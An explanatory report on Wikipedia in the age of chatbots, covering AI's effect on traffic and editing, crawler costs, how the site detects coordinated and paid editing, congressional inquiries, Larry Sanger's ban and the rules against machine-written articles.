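Wikipedia's editors don't rely on people asking questions, so a chatbot affects them less directly. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared page views, visitors, edits and editors in 12 languages before and after ChatGPT's launch. Page views were significantly lower only in Swedish, and the number of editors did not change significantly in most languages. The number of edits changed in several languages, but most of these, such as Farsi and Russian, are spoken where ChatGPT was unavailable, so something else was probably responsible.

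*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with new articles that did not. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan summarise the result as a larger decline in views for the similar articles, with weaker evidence of reduced editing. But among articles up to six months old, views and edits hardly changed for the similar articles and rose for the others. ChatGPT may have held back growth in the similar articles, or people may have become more interested in the subjects of the others.

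Neither study counted new editors separately, so neither could detect a drop in recruitment at a site that was keeping its veterans. The number of regular editors on English Wikipedia, about 40,000, could hold steady for years despite such a drop. Both studies also measured the early effects of ChatGPT, before AI answers became a standard part of Google search. There is fairly good evidence that AI has reduced visits from search, but little evidence yet that the lost visits have reduced editing.

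### What automated requests cost

Bots add to the Wikimedia Foundation's costs but do not donate in response to its banners. Wikimedia keeps copies of frequently requested pages in fast storage, called a cache, at data centres near its readers. When many people open an article about a famous actor, the cache can serve the same copy to all of them. The Tarnbeck article has perhaps two regular readers, so it is unlikely to be in the cache. A request for it has to travel to the main data centre, whose servers do more work to supply the page.

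People mostly request popular pages, but crawlers work through everything. The Signpost, reprinting the Foundation's account, reported in April 2025 that bots produced about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Per page view, bots therefore generated more than three times as much of this traffic as human readers. Engineers had to keep blocking crawlers to prevent problems for readers.

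Human readers can also strain the servers. Wikimedia gives the example of 8 May 2025, when the election of Pope Leo XIV drew many readers to pages that editors were constantly updating. Each edit made the stored copies of a page out of date, so the servers had to generate it again. Unlike crawler traffic, which continues all year, such surges are short.

Bandwidth used to download images and other media from Wikimedia grew by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, mainly because automated programs were copying pictures from Wikimedia Commons, the free media library, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, saw no excuse for crawling Wikipedia when the Wikimedia Foundation offers bulk downloads. His argument is strong for text, but the regular bulk downloads do not include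 the images.

Bots' page views have not risen steadily. Views from crawlers that identify themselves peaked at 5.9 billion in October 2023 and had fallen to 3.5 billion by March 2026, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. Views from unidentified programs peaked at 4.5 billion in September 2025. In 2025, bots viewed more than 88 billion pages, according to Pew Research Center.

### The Open Future study

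Tarkowski works for Open Future, a European think tank, and Valdelli for Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association, which commissioned their July 2026 study. They argue that Wikipedia gained readers, editors and donors from search engines but never formed a comparable relationship with social media, and that AI companies now take far more from it than they return. They call the likely result a "dark commons", a body of knowledge that commercial products draw on but its users no longer see. They worry less about server strain than about a few companies coming to control how people find and check knowledge.

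Their evidence is much stronger for falling visits than for falling participation, and they describe reduced editing as hypothetical. They also predict that Wikipedia and other knowledge commons will collapse as Stack Overflow did unless they act. That comparison leaves out Stack Overflow's eight years of decline before ChatGPT and how differently the two sites recruit volunteers. Somebody may still want to write about a town's history after a chatbot has summarised it, whereas a programmer whose problem a chatbot has solved has no reason to post it. Their description of "radical growth" in machine traffic is hard to reconcile with their own figures for the peaks in 2023 and 2025.

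The concern that wider use of Wikipedia's content elsewhere can reduce visits to the site that produces it is older than chatbots. Google began showing facts from Wikipedia beside its search results in 2012, and *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research* (Jankowski et al., 2025) traces the phrase for this problem, the "paradox of reuse", to a 2017 paper. The writer Molly White accepts the danger, but she welcomes new ways for people to reach free knowledge and objects mainly when AI companies exhaust the projects they draw on.

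The study's proposals won broad support when Tarkowski and his colleagues presented them at the Wikimania conference that month, according to Open Future's *Launch of Mosaic*. This is the organisers' own account, and the audience was likely to be sympathetic.

### Could AI answers send people back?

Google argues that AI Overviews help people find useful pages and send visitors to the sites they cite. Earlier research on news aggregators gives this some support, finding that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News closed in Spain. But an aggregator mostly shows links, while an AI Overview often answers the question itself. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite Pew research showing that people click about half as often when a summary appears, and that only 1% click a link inside it.

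The best evidence in Google's favour comes from Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki describe a 2026 study by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, which found AI Overviews raised daily comments in affected subreddits by 12%, with no detectable change in posts. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that the summaries made Reddit more visible because it had not ranked near the top for many searches. Wikipedia already ranked there, so a citation brought it less new attention. Reddit's losses in October 2026 suggest that such a gain may not last once more searches end with an AI answer.

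AI tools could also recruit contributors directly. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research finding that language models make it easier for new editors to start but raise the standard others expect of them. A newcomer who can't write fluent English might use a chatbot to draft a correction, though somebody would still have to check it. Chatbots could also show an edit link beside a fact taken from Wikipedia, so the woman from Tarnbeck could fix the old number. But she would have to notice the link and care enough to click it, and few people now click the links in AI summaries.

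## How Wikipedia detects and stops coordinated editing

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, so the site relies more on finding and undoing bad edits than on preventing them. Most of its checks cover one edit at a time, which works well against vandals. Coordinated editing, in which several accounts run by one or more people change pages together towards a hidden or shared aim, is harder to catch because each edit may look reasonable on its own.

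### One edit and the people who might stop it

Suppose a builder wants to sell riverside houses in Tarnbeck, and the town's Wikipedia article has a paragraph about a 2019 flood that damaged 140 homes. The builder hires a consultant, who opens a new account and starts editing the paragraph.

Edit filters check the consultant's change as soon as he presses save. These are rules that volunteers write and the software applies to every edit, for example "a new account is removing most of a section". A filter can warn the editor, tag the edit for review, or refuse to save it. If the consultant deletes the whole paragraph, a filter will probably tag the edit. If he shortens it to "Parts of the town experienced some flooding in 2019", the edit will probably pass, because filters catch only patterns that somebody has written a rule for.

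Seconds later, the edit reaches ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers have run on English Wikipedia since 2010. It was trained on thousands of edits that people had labelled as vandalism or harmless, and it automatically reverts any edit that scores above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold by deciding how many good edits they will let it wrongly revert. By their estimate, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism if it wrongly reverts one good edit in 1,000, and about 55% if it wrongly reverts one in 400. It would probably revert an obscenity in the flood paragraph at once, but it would score a euphemism like ordinary text.

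In 2011 the bot stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a stretch, and the researchers R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used the gaps to measure its effect. Without the bot, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long. People did eventually revert them, so the bot's main contribution is speed, which matters because a chatbot may fetch the page before the edit is reverted.

The Wikimedia Foundation also runs models that estimate how likely each edit is to be harmful, but the models don't revert edits. Volunteers called patrollers use the scores to decide which edits to check first in a live list of recent changes, so they may never look at an edit with a low score. The models were trained on edits that volunteers had judged harmful, and early versions gave logged-out editors higher risk scores than registered ones. A consultant hired to change an article could probably lower his risk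 scores by first spending a few months making minor corrections to other pages.

If the patrollers miss the edit, catching it depends on the people who have the article on their watchlists. The volunteer who grew up in Tarnbeck remembers the flood and may spot the softer wording that evening, but if she has stopped editing, perhaps nobody will notice it.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers undo about 90% of bad edits within a day. Such figures count only the edits that somebody reverted, so they leave out manipulation that nobody caught. A 2016 study by Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec has the same limit, because it covers only articles that editors had exposed as hoaxes. Volunteers flagged about nine in ten of these within a day, while roughly one in a hundred lasted more than a year.

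The three researchers also showed people a hoax beside a genuine article and asked which was which. People chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that used information such as the creator's editing record and the links from other articles was right 86% of the time. Skilled manipulation often reads well, so investigators usually learn more from an account's history than from its writing.

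Administrators can also restrict who edits a page that is repeatedly disrupted. The most common restriction blocks accounts less than four days old or with fewer than ten edits, and a stricter one requires 30 days and 500 edits. These restrictions stop crowds and throwaway accounts, but they also turn away honest newcomers. People can get around them by preparing accounts in advance, and no administrator would lock the Tarnbeck article over one unremarkable edit.

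Now suppose the volunteer restores the paragraph and cites the regional newspaper. The consultant can't keep changing it back, because editors who revert the same page more than three times in a day risk a block. He has to make his case on the article's talk page, where editors settle disputes by consensus, weighing arguments against the site's rules instead of counting votes. He argues that one flood gets "undue weight", the editors' term for coverage out of proportion to a subject's place in published sources. Then an account that nobody has seen before joins the discussion and agrees with him.

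The source rules help the volunteer here because she has a newspaper report and the builder has none. They would help less if the builder had placed flattering stories in the local press, or if the only good account of the flood were in an archive that no editor could visit.

An editor who finds a newcomer's timing suspicious can open a sockpuppet investigation. A sockpuppet is an extra account that one person uses to look like someone else. The editor must first present evidence, such as two accounts sharing the same misspellings and editing the same obscure pages. A small group of trusted editors, called checkusers, can then compare the accounts' IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) and browser details. The software logs every lookup, and policy forbids checks made out of curiosity. If the data match, an administrator blocks both accounts, and other editors review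 everything those accounts wrote.

A careful consultant can avoid a match by using a separate connection for each account or by paying a colleague in another city. He also benefits from delay, because the servers keep the technical data for only 90 days. Until November 2025, anyone could see the IP address of a logged-out editor, and people sometimes noticed that edits to a company's article came from the company's own network. English Wikipedia now hides those addresses from everyone except administrators and approved volunteers, a change that The Signpost described shortly before it took effect. This protects editors who live under hostile governments, but it also means fewer people can spot suspicious edits this way.

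Long disputes that spread across many pages can go to the Arbitration Committee. Jimmy Wales created the committee in December 2003, and it had 15 members in October 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee* page. It rules on editors' conduct and normally refuses to decide what an article should contain. Cases take months, and the committee would not hear one about a single paragraph on Tarnbeck.

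The Wikimedia Foundation can ban a person from all its sites, usually for serious harassment, threats or other long-term abuse. It banned only 93 people between 2012 and September 2021, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021).

### Paid editors

English Wikipedia's best-known paid-editing case is Orangemoody, which editors named after one of the accounts involved. The people behind it looked for drafts that volunteers had rejected, mostly about small businesses, businesspeople and artists, and used one account to write a new version. Someone posing as an experienced Wikipedia editor then contacted the subject and offered to publish the article for a fee. Some clients also paid a monthly charge to protect the article from deletion.

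In the summer of 2015, complaints and odd patterns in new articles led editors to a group of coordinated accounts. After several weeks of work, they announced on 31 August that they had blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. The activity they documented went back only to about the end of April, but checkusers can't look much further than three months into the past. The investigators suspected from the quality of the work that the scheme was older.

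The Orangemoody ring had already been breaking a 2014 rule in the Foundation's terms of use that requires paid editors to disclose who pays them. By 2018, English Wikipedia had limited the review of new pages to approved volunteers and stopped brand-new accounts from publishing articles directly. The ring was one reason for these changes, and another was that reviewers were struggling with a large backlog of poor articles.

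Editors caught Orangemoody because it was big and repetitive. The builder's consultant in Tarnbeck has closer parallels in public relations. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, alleged that the London firm Portland Communications had paid contractors to edit articles about its clients. The Bureau had evidence of such edits between 2016 and 2024, and a firm called Web3 Consulting made many of the earlier ones, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*. Nobody has suggested that Portland's founder, Tim Allan, who was working for the British prime minister when the story appeared, ordered the edits or knew about them.

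One alleged client was the state of Qatar, which hired Portland in 2013, according to The Jerusalem Post. *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how the consultants also removed criticism and independent evaluations of AGRA, an African farming organisation that the Gates Foundation supports, from the article about it. Volunteers had eventually banned a network of 26 sockpuppets on suspicion of paid editing, but Wikipedia undid the edits only after the violations became public.

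Volunteers caught the accounts, but it took journalists with sources outside Wikipedia to establish who was paying. Blocking an account leaves its old edits in place until somebody reads through them. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that blatant changes are easy to identify, while small ones lend a story credibility because readers hardly notice them. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) includes his warning that such material is very hard to pull back once it has spread. It would have spread, for example, to any chatbot that learned from the AGRA article before it was repaired.

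Paid editing is also much easier to suspect than to prove. In 2025 the San Francisco Standard reported that an unidentified editor was removing controversy from the article on the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, and raised the possibility that Lurie's consultants were responsible. In *Wikimedia Foundation loses a round in court*, in The Signpost, Kolbe, Smallbones and HaeB (2025) checked the page history and found that the software credited this editor with 54.5% of the article's text, although the account had made only two edits there. That is strange, but a page history can't show whether anyone paid for the work.

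### Insiders and quiet pages

All the checks described so far assume that the people running them want a neutral article. That was not true on Croatian Wikipedia, where, for about nine years from around 2011, a group of administrators rewrote history articles to suit their nationalist politics. They played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and blocked editors who objected. They also controlled the page locks and much of the argument over which sources counted, so readers who corrected an article were themselves penalized.

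The problems on Croatian Wikipedia were visible without sophisticated detection. Croatian newspapers covered them in 2013, and the country's education minister advised students not to use the site. Complaints went to the forum where editors of all Wikimedia projects discuss shared problems, but little came of them because each language edition governs itself. In November 2020, editors from across the projects voted to ban one of the leading administrators from every project, and other administrators lost their powers in the following months. The Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's report on the case in 2021.

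Wikipedia has since responded by slightly reducing the self-government of its local editions. The Foundation's trustees approved a code of conduct for every edition in December 2020, and volunteers have since elected a committee that can intervene when an edition fails to enforce it. It is unclear whether a committee working mainly in English could recognise a slanted history article in a language of five million speakers.

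An editor of Chinese Wikipedia called Zhemao wrote more than 200 linked articles about medieval Russia between 2012 and 2022, many of them about wars, princes and a silver mine that never existed. She claimed to be a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history and used at least four other accounts to support her work. Other volunteers admired the articles and gave her an award. She later admitted that she had no such degree and could not read the Russian scholarship she cited.

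Her articles got past every layer of detection. The text was fluent, so filters and bots did not flag it. The footnotes looked scholarly, and few editors of the Chinese edition could check a Russian book. Nobody disputed the articles, so nobody had reason to request a check of her accounts. A Chinese novelist called Yifan found the hoax in June 2022 while researching a story. Russian speakers helped him discover that some of the cited pages and editions did not exist. Editors then blocked her accounts and deleted most of the articles within weeks.

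One of the few cases in which the Foundation acted on infiltration also involved the Chinese edition. In September 2021 it banned seven users from mainland China and removed the administrator powers of a dozen others. Hong Kong Free Press reported that the Foundation feared governments or groups could extort or persecute people who had access to personal data. Checkusers can see which internet connections an editor uses, so a hostile insider in that role could expose the editors the system is supposed to protect.

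Small editions can also fail without an insider. In 2025 an editor named Grnrchst noticed that a little-known American composer had articles in 335 languages, more than any country or religion had. Grnrchst traced the articles to a self-promotion effort that had lasted more than a decade and used as many as 200 accounts. Many of the editions had no active administrators. Within about a month, volunteers had cut the number of articles to 20. Kolbe and colleagues noted that the technology site Ars Technica covered the investigation.

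| Case | How long it ran | Who exposed it | From exposure to clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orangemoody, English edition | At least three months | Wikipedia editors | Several weeks |
| Portland's alleged edits, English edition | Up to eight years | Editors blocked accounts, journalists named the firm | Editors reverted the known edits after the exposure |
| Administrators of the Croatian edition | About nine years | Editors and newspapers, by 2013 | About seven years |
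| Invented Russian history, Chinese edition | About ten years | A novelist | Weeks |
| Composer in 335 languages | More than ten years | One editor | About a month |

Crude campaigns are caught quickly on large editions because they leave many traces and many people are looking. Orangemoody used 381 accounts, while Zhemao used about five. But size explains only part of this, since Zhemao wrote on the Chinese edition, which has more than a million articles, and the Portland edits stayed up on the English edition, the largest. The number of people who can check a page and are independent of whoever wrote it seems to matter more, so a subject that few editors understand has the same weakness as an edition with few editors.

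Patient insiders are hard to catch because most checks are less strict with accounts that have behaved well for a long time, and anyone can build such a record. The cases also suggest that clean-up is fast once independent editors look at the evidence, though the Croatian case took longer because the accused were in charge.

### The Israel and Palestine case

Coordinated editing is hardest to identify where many people hold strong views and would edit the same pages anyway. English Wikipedia's articles on Israel and Palestine are the clearest example. Only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits may edit them, and the Arbitration Committee has heard five cases about them.

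The fifth case ended in January 2025. The committee barred eight editors from the subject for conduct such as edit warring and hostility towards opponents. The eight came from both sides of the dispute. The committee also created a milder penalty for people who edit mostly about the conflict, which limits the subject to a third of their edits in any 30 days. The committee did not rule on whether the articles were biased. An editor was still asking for clarification of the decision in December 2025, according to *Clarification and Amendment* on Wikipedia's arbitration requests page.

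In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported that 30 editors had worked together to put anti-Israel bias and misleading claims into articles. Members of Congress cited the report in a letter to the Foundation, released by the office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat. They pointed out that five of the eight editors the committee had barred were on the ADL's list, and asked whether the Foundation had investigated possible links between prolific editors and Iran or Hamas.

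The overlap shows that the ADL identified some editors whom other volunteers also considered disruptive, but not that the 30 worked together. The committee took no action against 25 of them. Editors who share an opinion and watch the same pages will support one another in votes without any secret arrangement, so their voting records look much the same whether or not they conspired. Evidence of coordination, such as private messages, usually has to come from outside the site. The ADL also has a stake in the dispute, and in 2024 Wikipedia's editors rated it an unreliable source on the conflict. Its supporters took that rating as further proof of Wikipedia's bias.

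### The congressional inquiry

The US House Oversight Committee (2025), chaired by Republican James Comer, wrote to the Foundation on 27 August 2025 about organised efforts to bias Wikipedia. It cited the ADL's report and a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, about pro-Russian manipulation of Wikipedia and of news sites that AI developers use for training. The committee gave the Foundation two weeks to supply records going back to January 2023.

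The committee made six requests. It asked for the Foundation's analyses of possible coordination by foreign states, its analyses of coordination by universities or other groups, its editorial and disciplinary policies, and any studies of bias concerning antisemitism and Israel. It also asked for the Arbitration Committee's records of disputes over editors' conduct, and for the names, IP addresses, registration dates and activity logs of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had acted against.

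The House Oversight Committee cited effects on AI as part of its reason for the inquiry. Its announcement, *Comer and Mace Investigate Efforts to Manipulate Information on Wikipedia* (2025), described AI chatbots as increasingly reliant on Wikipedia for credible, unbiased information. That is true, but the committee did not measure how manipulated articles had affected any chatbot's answers. Slanted articles on the war in Gaza probably have little effect through training, since the training data also includes an enormous amount about the war from other sources. Harm would more plausibly come from a chatbot fetching a slanted article and summarising it.

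The request for identities drew the sharpest objections. Techdirt, a technology site, argued in *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) that the US Constitution's protection of free speech leaves Congress no authority to investigate a private website's editorial choices. Identifying editors can also put them in danger. In a British court case that summer, an anonymous Wikipedia editor described threats against administrators, and the government did not challenge the evidence. If the Foundation followed its usual practice of keeping technical data for only 90 days, it would have had little of that data to hand over.

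A narrower inquiry would be easier to defend. Congress has a fair interest in whether foreign governments manipulate a site that Americans use directly and through chatbots, and the Foundation could describe its policies and its own analyses without naming anyone. Editors' names would add little, and editors who expect Congress to ask for them may stop working on the subjects that most need careful editing.

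The Foundation replied politely but released little in public. It first welcomed the chance to discuss "safeguarding the integrity of information". In late October 2025 the committee's staff said the Foundation was engaging with them but had not satisfied the request for documents. The Foundation insisted that it had responded and was in regular contact. JNS reported both statements in *Six weeks after deadline, House panel still awaits bias, Jew-hatred materials*. Both can be true, because the Foundation could have answered the letter without producing everything requested.

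Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had sent his own letter on 3 October, describing a coordinated group that had made more than 1.5 million edits over ten years to push antisemitic narratives. Even a large number of edits does not show coordination. Cruz also accused the Foundation of intervening in editorial decisions, apparently because the Arbitration Committee, whose members are volunteers, had barred the eight editors. In *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*, a lawyer for the Foundation complained that people keep assuming a central body controls editing, when no such body exists.

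His answer is accurate, but it won't satisfy a critic who objects to the lack of such a body. Nobody at the Foundation can order editors to rewrite an article, and if editors could not agree on how to fix a biased one, no one else would be responsible for doing so.

An earlier threat came from the Justice Department in April 2025, when Ed Martin, then the acting US attorney in Washington, wrote to the Foundation alleging that it let foreign actors spread propaganda and questioning its tax exemption. The Foundation still has the exemption. *Are we embarrassed yet?* (Czarking0, 2026) sets out a draft request for Martin's later records on Wikipedia. In the discussion below it, another Signpost writer noted that neither congressional inquiry had reached a hearing, which was still the case in August 2026. The House committee made its request by letter without a subpoena, so the Foundation was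 under no legal order to comply. The request will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the next one renews it.

The Foundation has continued to work on the matter. It hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby in Washington in the second quarter of 2026, with a team of four, for a reported $150,000, according to Legis1, a political data service.

### Larry Sanger's ban

Larry Sanger, who helped start Wikipedia, welcomed the House inquiry. He had told President Trump and Elon Musk that the government was paying people to make biased edits, and he repeated the concern to Congress in *On the cybersecurity subcommittee’s Wikipedia investigation*. The Signpost looked into his claim about federal employees and found only minor cases of them editing at all. Sanger did not supply evidence.

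More broadly, Sanger argues that Wikipedia has abandoned neutrality and now reflects the views of a small, mostly anonymous group of powerful editors. In autumn 2025 he proposed rival articles on the same subject, an end to the lists of disfavoured sources and public identification of the most powerful editors (The Signpost, *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*, 2025).

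His complaint is strongest on the list of sources. Editors rate hundreds of publications for reliability, and a poor rating makes an outlet very hard to cite on any page. A discussion among a few dozen people can therefore affect thousands of articles. Critics say the ratings shut out right-leaning media. Defenders reply that the ratings reflect each outlet's record on facts and that editors judge reliability in context. Both could be right if outlets on one side have published more false stories and editors have also been quicker to notice that side's errors.

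In June 2026 Sanger proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group within Wikipedia that would give more room to views he considers disfavoured. While editors were debating whether to recognise it, he posted a link to the debate to his 91,000 followers on X, saying that many people opposed the idea and many supported it. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer administrator, told 404 Media that Sanger had ignored a warning about similar behaviour two months earlier (*Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*).

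Wikipedia forbids canvassing, which means selectively inviting people likely to take one side in a discussion. On 22 June, editors decided to ban Sanger indefinitely. The administrator who closed the discussion found general agreement that he had canvassed and was not there to build an encyclopedia. Many editors also feared that his statements encouraged people to expose the identities of anonymous volunteers. Some participants preferred to bar him only from certain subjects or policy debates, but those options did not win consensus.

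Discussions about such bans should stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator banned Sanger before the time was up. A second administrator reinstated the ban after a further ten hours, according to *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026). Sanger denies that he canvassed and called the process a kangaroo court with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge, according to *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (Bandler, 2026). In *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show*, Sanger blamed a clique of ideologically motivated bullies.

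His description of the process is fair but incomplete. Editors decide community bans in an open discussion where the accusers are also the judges. The Arbitration Committee, which has separate stages for evidence and decision, would have been more like a court. One editor argued in The Signpost's comments that a reprimand and a short block would have been enough for someone with a clean block record. Another said he had voted for the ban because Sanger was making credible threats to Wikipedia and its editors.

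Britta Gustafson, who has edited since Wikipedia's first months, defended the ban on Sanger in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). She wrote that canvassing broke the rules, though proposing the group did not. Discussions on Wikipedia are public, and editors can check one another's past contributions for bias or conflicts of interest, but they can't do that with a crowd recruited elsewhere. In her experience, the existing rules can produce balanced articles if people bring better sources and stay calm. In DT Next's *Editing ban*, a Foundation press officer also attributed the ban to the attempt to sway internal votes, not to Sanger's opinions.

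Gustafson is persuasive about the ban, and Wikipedia needs its rule against canvassing. Without it, anyone with a large following could outvote the volunteers on any page, whether on behalf of a builder in Tarnbeck or a foreign ministry. But when a site's regular editors lean one way, the rule also makes it hard to openly recruit people who lean the other way, which would be the obvious remedy. Critics have to join one at a time, learn the customs and win arguments under rules that the existing editors wrote.

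Researchers can partly measure whether the editors lean one way. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics in Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Wikipedia's wording leaned more towards the Democrats, but the gap shrank in articles that editors had revised many times. This is compatible with Gustafson's admission that second-tier articles don't consistently get robust attention.

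After the ban, Berrien's *Wikipedia Silences Own Founder's Attempt To Moderate*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, relayed critics' claim that Wikipedia's liberal tilt now passes straight into AI models. The closest thing to a test of this is a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He found that Wikipedia tended to mention right-of-centre public figures in somewhat more negative language than left-of-centre ones, and that an OpenAI language model made some similar associations. The model could also have learned these associations from news reports and books, and Rozado had no version trained without Wikipedia to compare it with.

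## Machine-written text and the limits of volunteer review

Wikipedia's checks have relied partly on writing taking time. The people behind Orangemoody had to rewrite every article they sold, which limited how many they could submit for review. A chatbot can write an article of the same length in under a minute, but a volunteer checking it still has to find and read the sources.

### How a backlog grows

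Review capacity is how much new content a volunteer community can check in a given time. When more arrives than the volunteers can check, the rest has to wait:

backlog at the end of the week = backlog at the start + arrivals − reviews

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the volunteers on a small site spend 50 hours a week reviewing new articles. At 30 minutes each, they can check 100 a week, enough to keep up when 90 arrive. If chatbots push arrivals up to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 2,600 after a year. If each check also takes 40 minutes, the volunteers manage only 75 articles a week and the backlog reaches 3,900. They could keep pace by giving each article 20 minutes, but they would miss more errors.

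Volunteers probably take longer to check articles now, because chatbots can make careless work look careful. Before chatbots, a hasty article often had spelling mistakes, broken formatting and no footnotes, so a volunteer could reject it in seconds. A chatbot gives the same writer tidy paragraphs and a list of references. Asked about Tarnbeck, it might write that a paper mill opened there in 1874 and cite a real history of the county. The reviewer would have to consult the book to find out that it never mentions a mill.

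Wiki Education, an American non-profit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, ran 3,078 articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178, and about half of the organisation's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing them. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, more than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained claims that their cited sources did not support, even though the sources were real and looked relevant. People misread sources too, so this result would be more informative alongside the same check of articles that Pangram did not flag.

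Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal social contract under which editors put enough effort into their contributions that others don't have to clean up after them. Most writers once had to put in some of that effort just to produce an article, but they can now skip it by using a language model.

AI can also speed up reviewing. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which an editor, Tilman Bayer, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in each day's featured article, which is chosen from those volunteers rate most highly. The model flagged 56 possible errors over a month. Somebody still had to check each one, but checking one doubtful sentence takes less time than checking a whole article.

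### How much of Wikipedia is machine-written

A page's history shows which account added a sentence but not whether a chatbot wrote it, so researchers rely on detection programs. These miss some machine-written text and wrongly flag some human writing. If p is the true share of machine-written articles, s the share of them that the program catches and f the share of human-written articles that it wrongly flags, then:

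share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

The best-known estimate for Wikipedia comes from Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff at Princeton University. They adjusted two detectors to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, then ran them on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. The detectors flagged just over 5% of the new articles. Allowing for false positives, the true share was about 4% if the detectors caught every machine-written article, and about 8% if they caught half. The shares in German, French and Italian were lower. Many of the flagged English articles were of poor quality, and some promoted a business or one side of a political dispute.

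A detector that wrongly flags more human writing can make such a count worthless. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports that one program caught 87% of machine-written encyclopedia entries but also flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written ones, or 17%. The program was not built for encyclopedia entries, and the machine-written ones came from an old OpenAI model, so these figures don't apply to every detector. But if 50 of 1,000 new articles were machine-written, a program with those error rates would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 161 human-written ones. Nearly four in five of the flagged articles would be human work.

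Wiki Education therefore treats a flag from Pangram as a reason to check the text. During the first half of 2026, it also automatically emailed participants when Pangram flagged their edits, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026).

The Princeton estimate is more than two years old, and machine-written text has since spread quickly across the rest of the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for detection errors separately by language, type of site and length of text. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites with the most and best-connected incoming links.

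This last group includes Wikimedia, but also WordPress.org, Yahoo and the *Financial Times*, so 11.6% is not an estimate for Wikipedia. Some error also remains after the correction. For 2019, when very few people used language models to write web pages, the method gives between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on the group of sites.

Programs wrote Wikipedia articles long before chatbots did. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) notes that programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and that one user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic. One of the first such programs turned US census tables into short articles about towns. It put figures such as population into fixed sentences, so a volunteer could trace any mistake to the table or the template, whereas a chatbot can make a different mistake in each article.

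### English Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia volunteers started WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair machine-written text. They also compiled a public guide to the signs of AI writing, such as promotional adjectives and footnotes that have nothing to do with the subject. They have to keep updating the guide because models change. People who want to hide their use of AI can also read it.

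In August 2025 editors agreed that administrators could delete the most obvious cases without the usual week of discussion. The rule covers new pages with signs that any reasonable person would have removed after reading the page: remarks addressed to the chatbot's user, implausible references that do not exist, or nonsensical citations.

Fast deletion saves a lot of reviewing time when many pages show these signs. In the invented example, suppose 60 of the 150 weekly articles show them and volunteers can reject each of those in two minutes. The volunteers then have time to check 72 of the other 90, so the backlog grows by 18 a week instead of 75. But people can avoid the rule by deleting the chatbot's stray remarks and checking that the references exist. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the clean-up project, called fast deletion a "band-aid".

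On 24 November 2025 editors adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison, against using language models to write new articles from scratch. It did not prohibit adding machine-written paragraphs to existing articles, and many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

Wikipedia's editors replaced their guideline on writing articles with large language models on 20 March 2026. By then, complaints to administrators increasingly concerned language models, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The new guideline prohibits using the models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition, under separate rules that require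 them to know the original language well enough to check the translation.

Quartz reported the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports gave 44 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, wrote that more than 40 editors took part and that support was overwhelming. Very few of the edition's about 40,000 regular editors voted, which is normal for Wikipedia.

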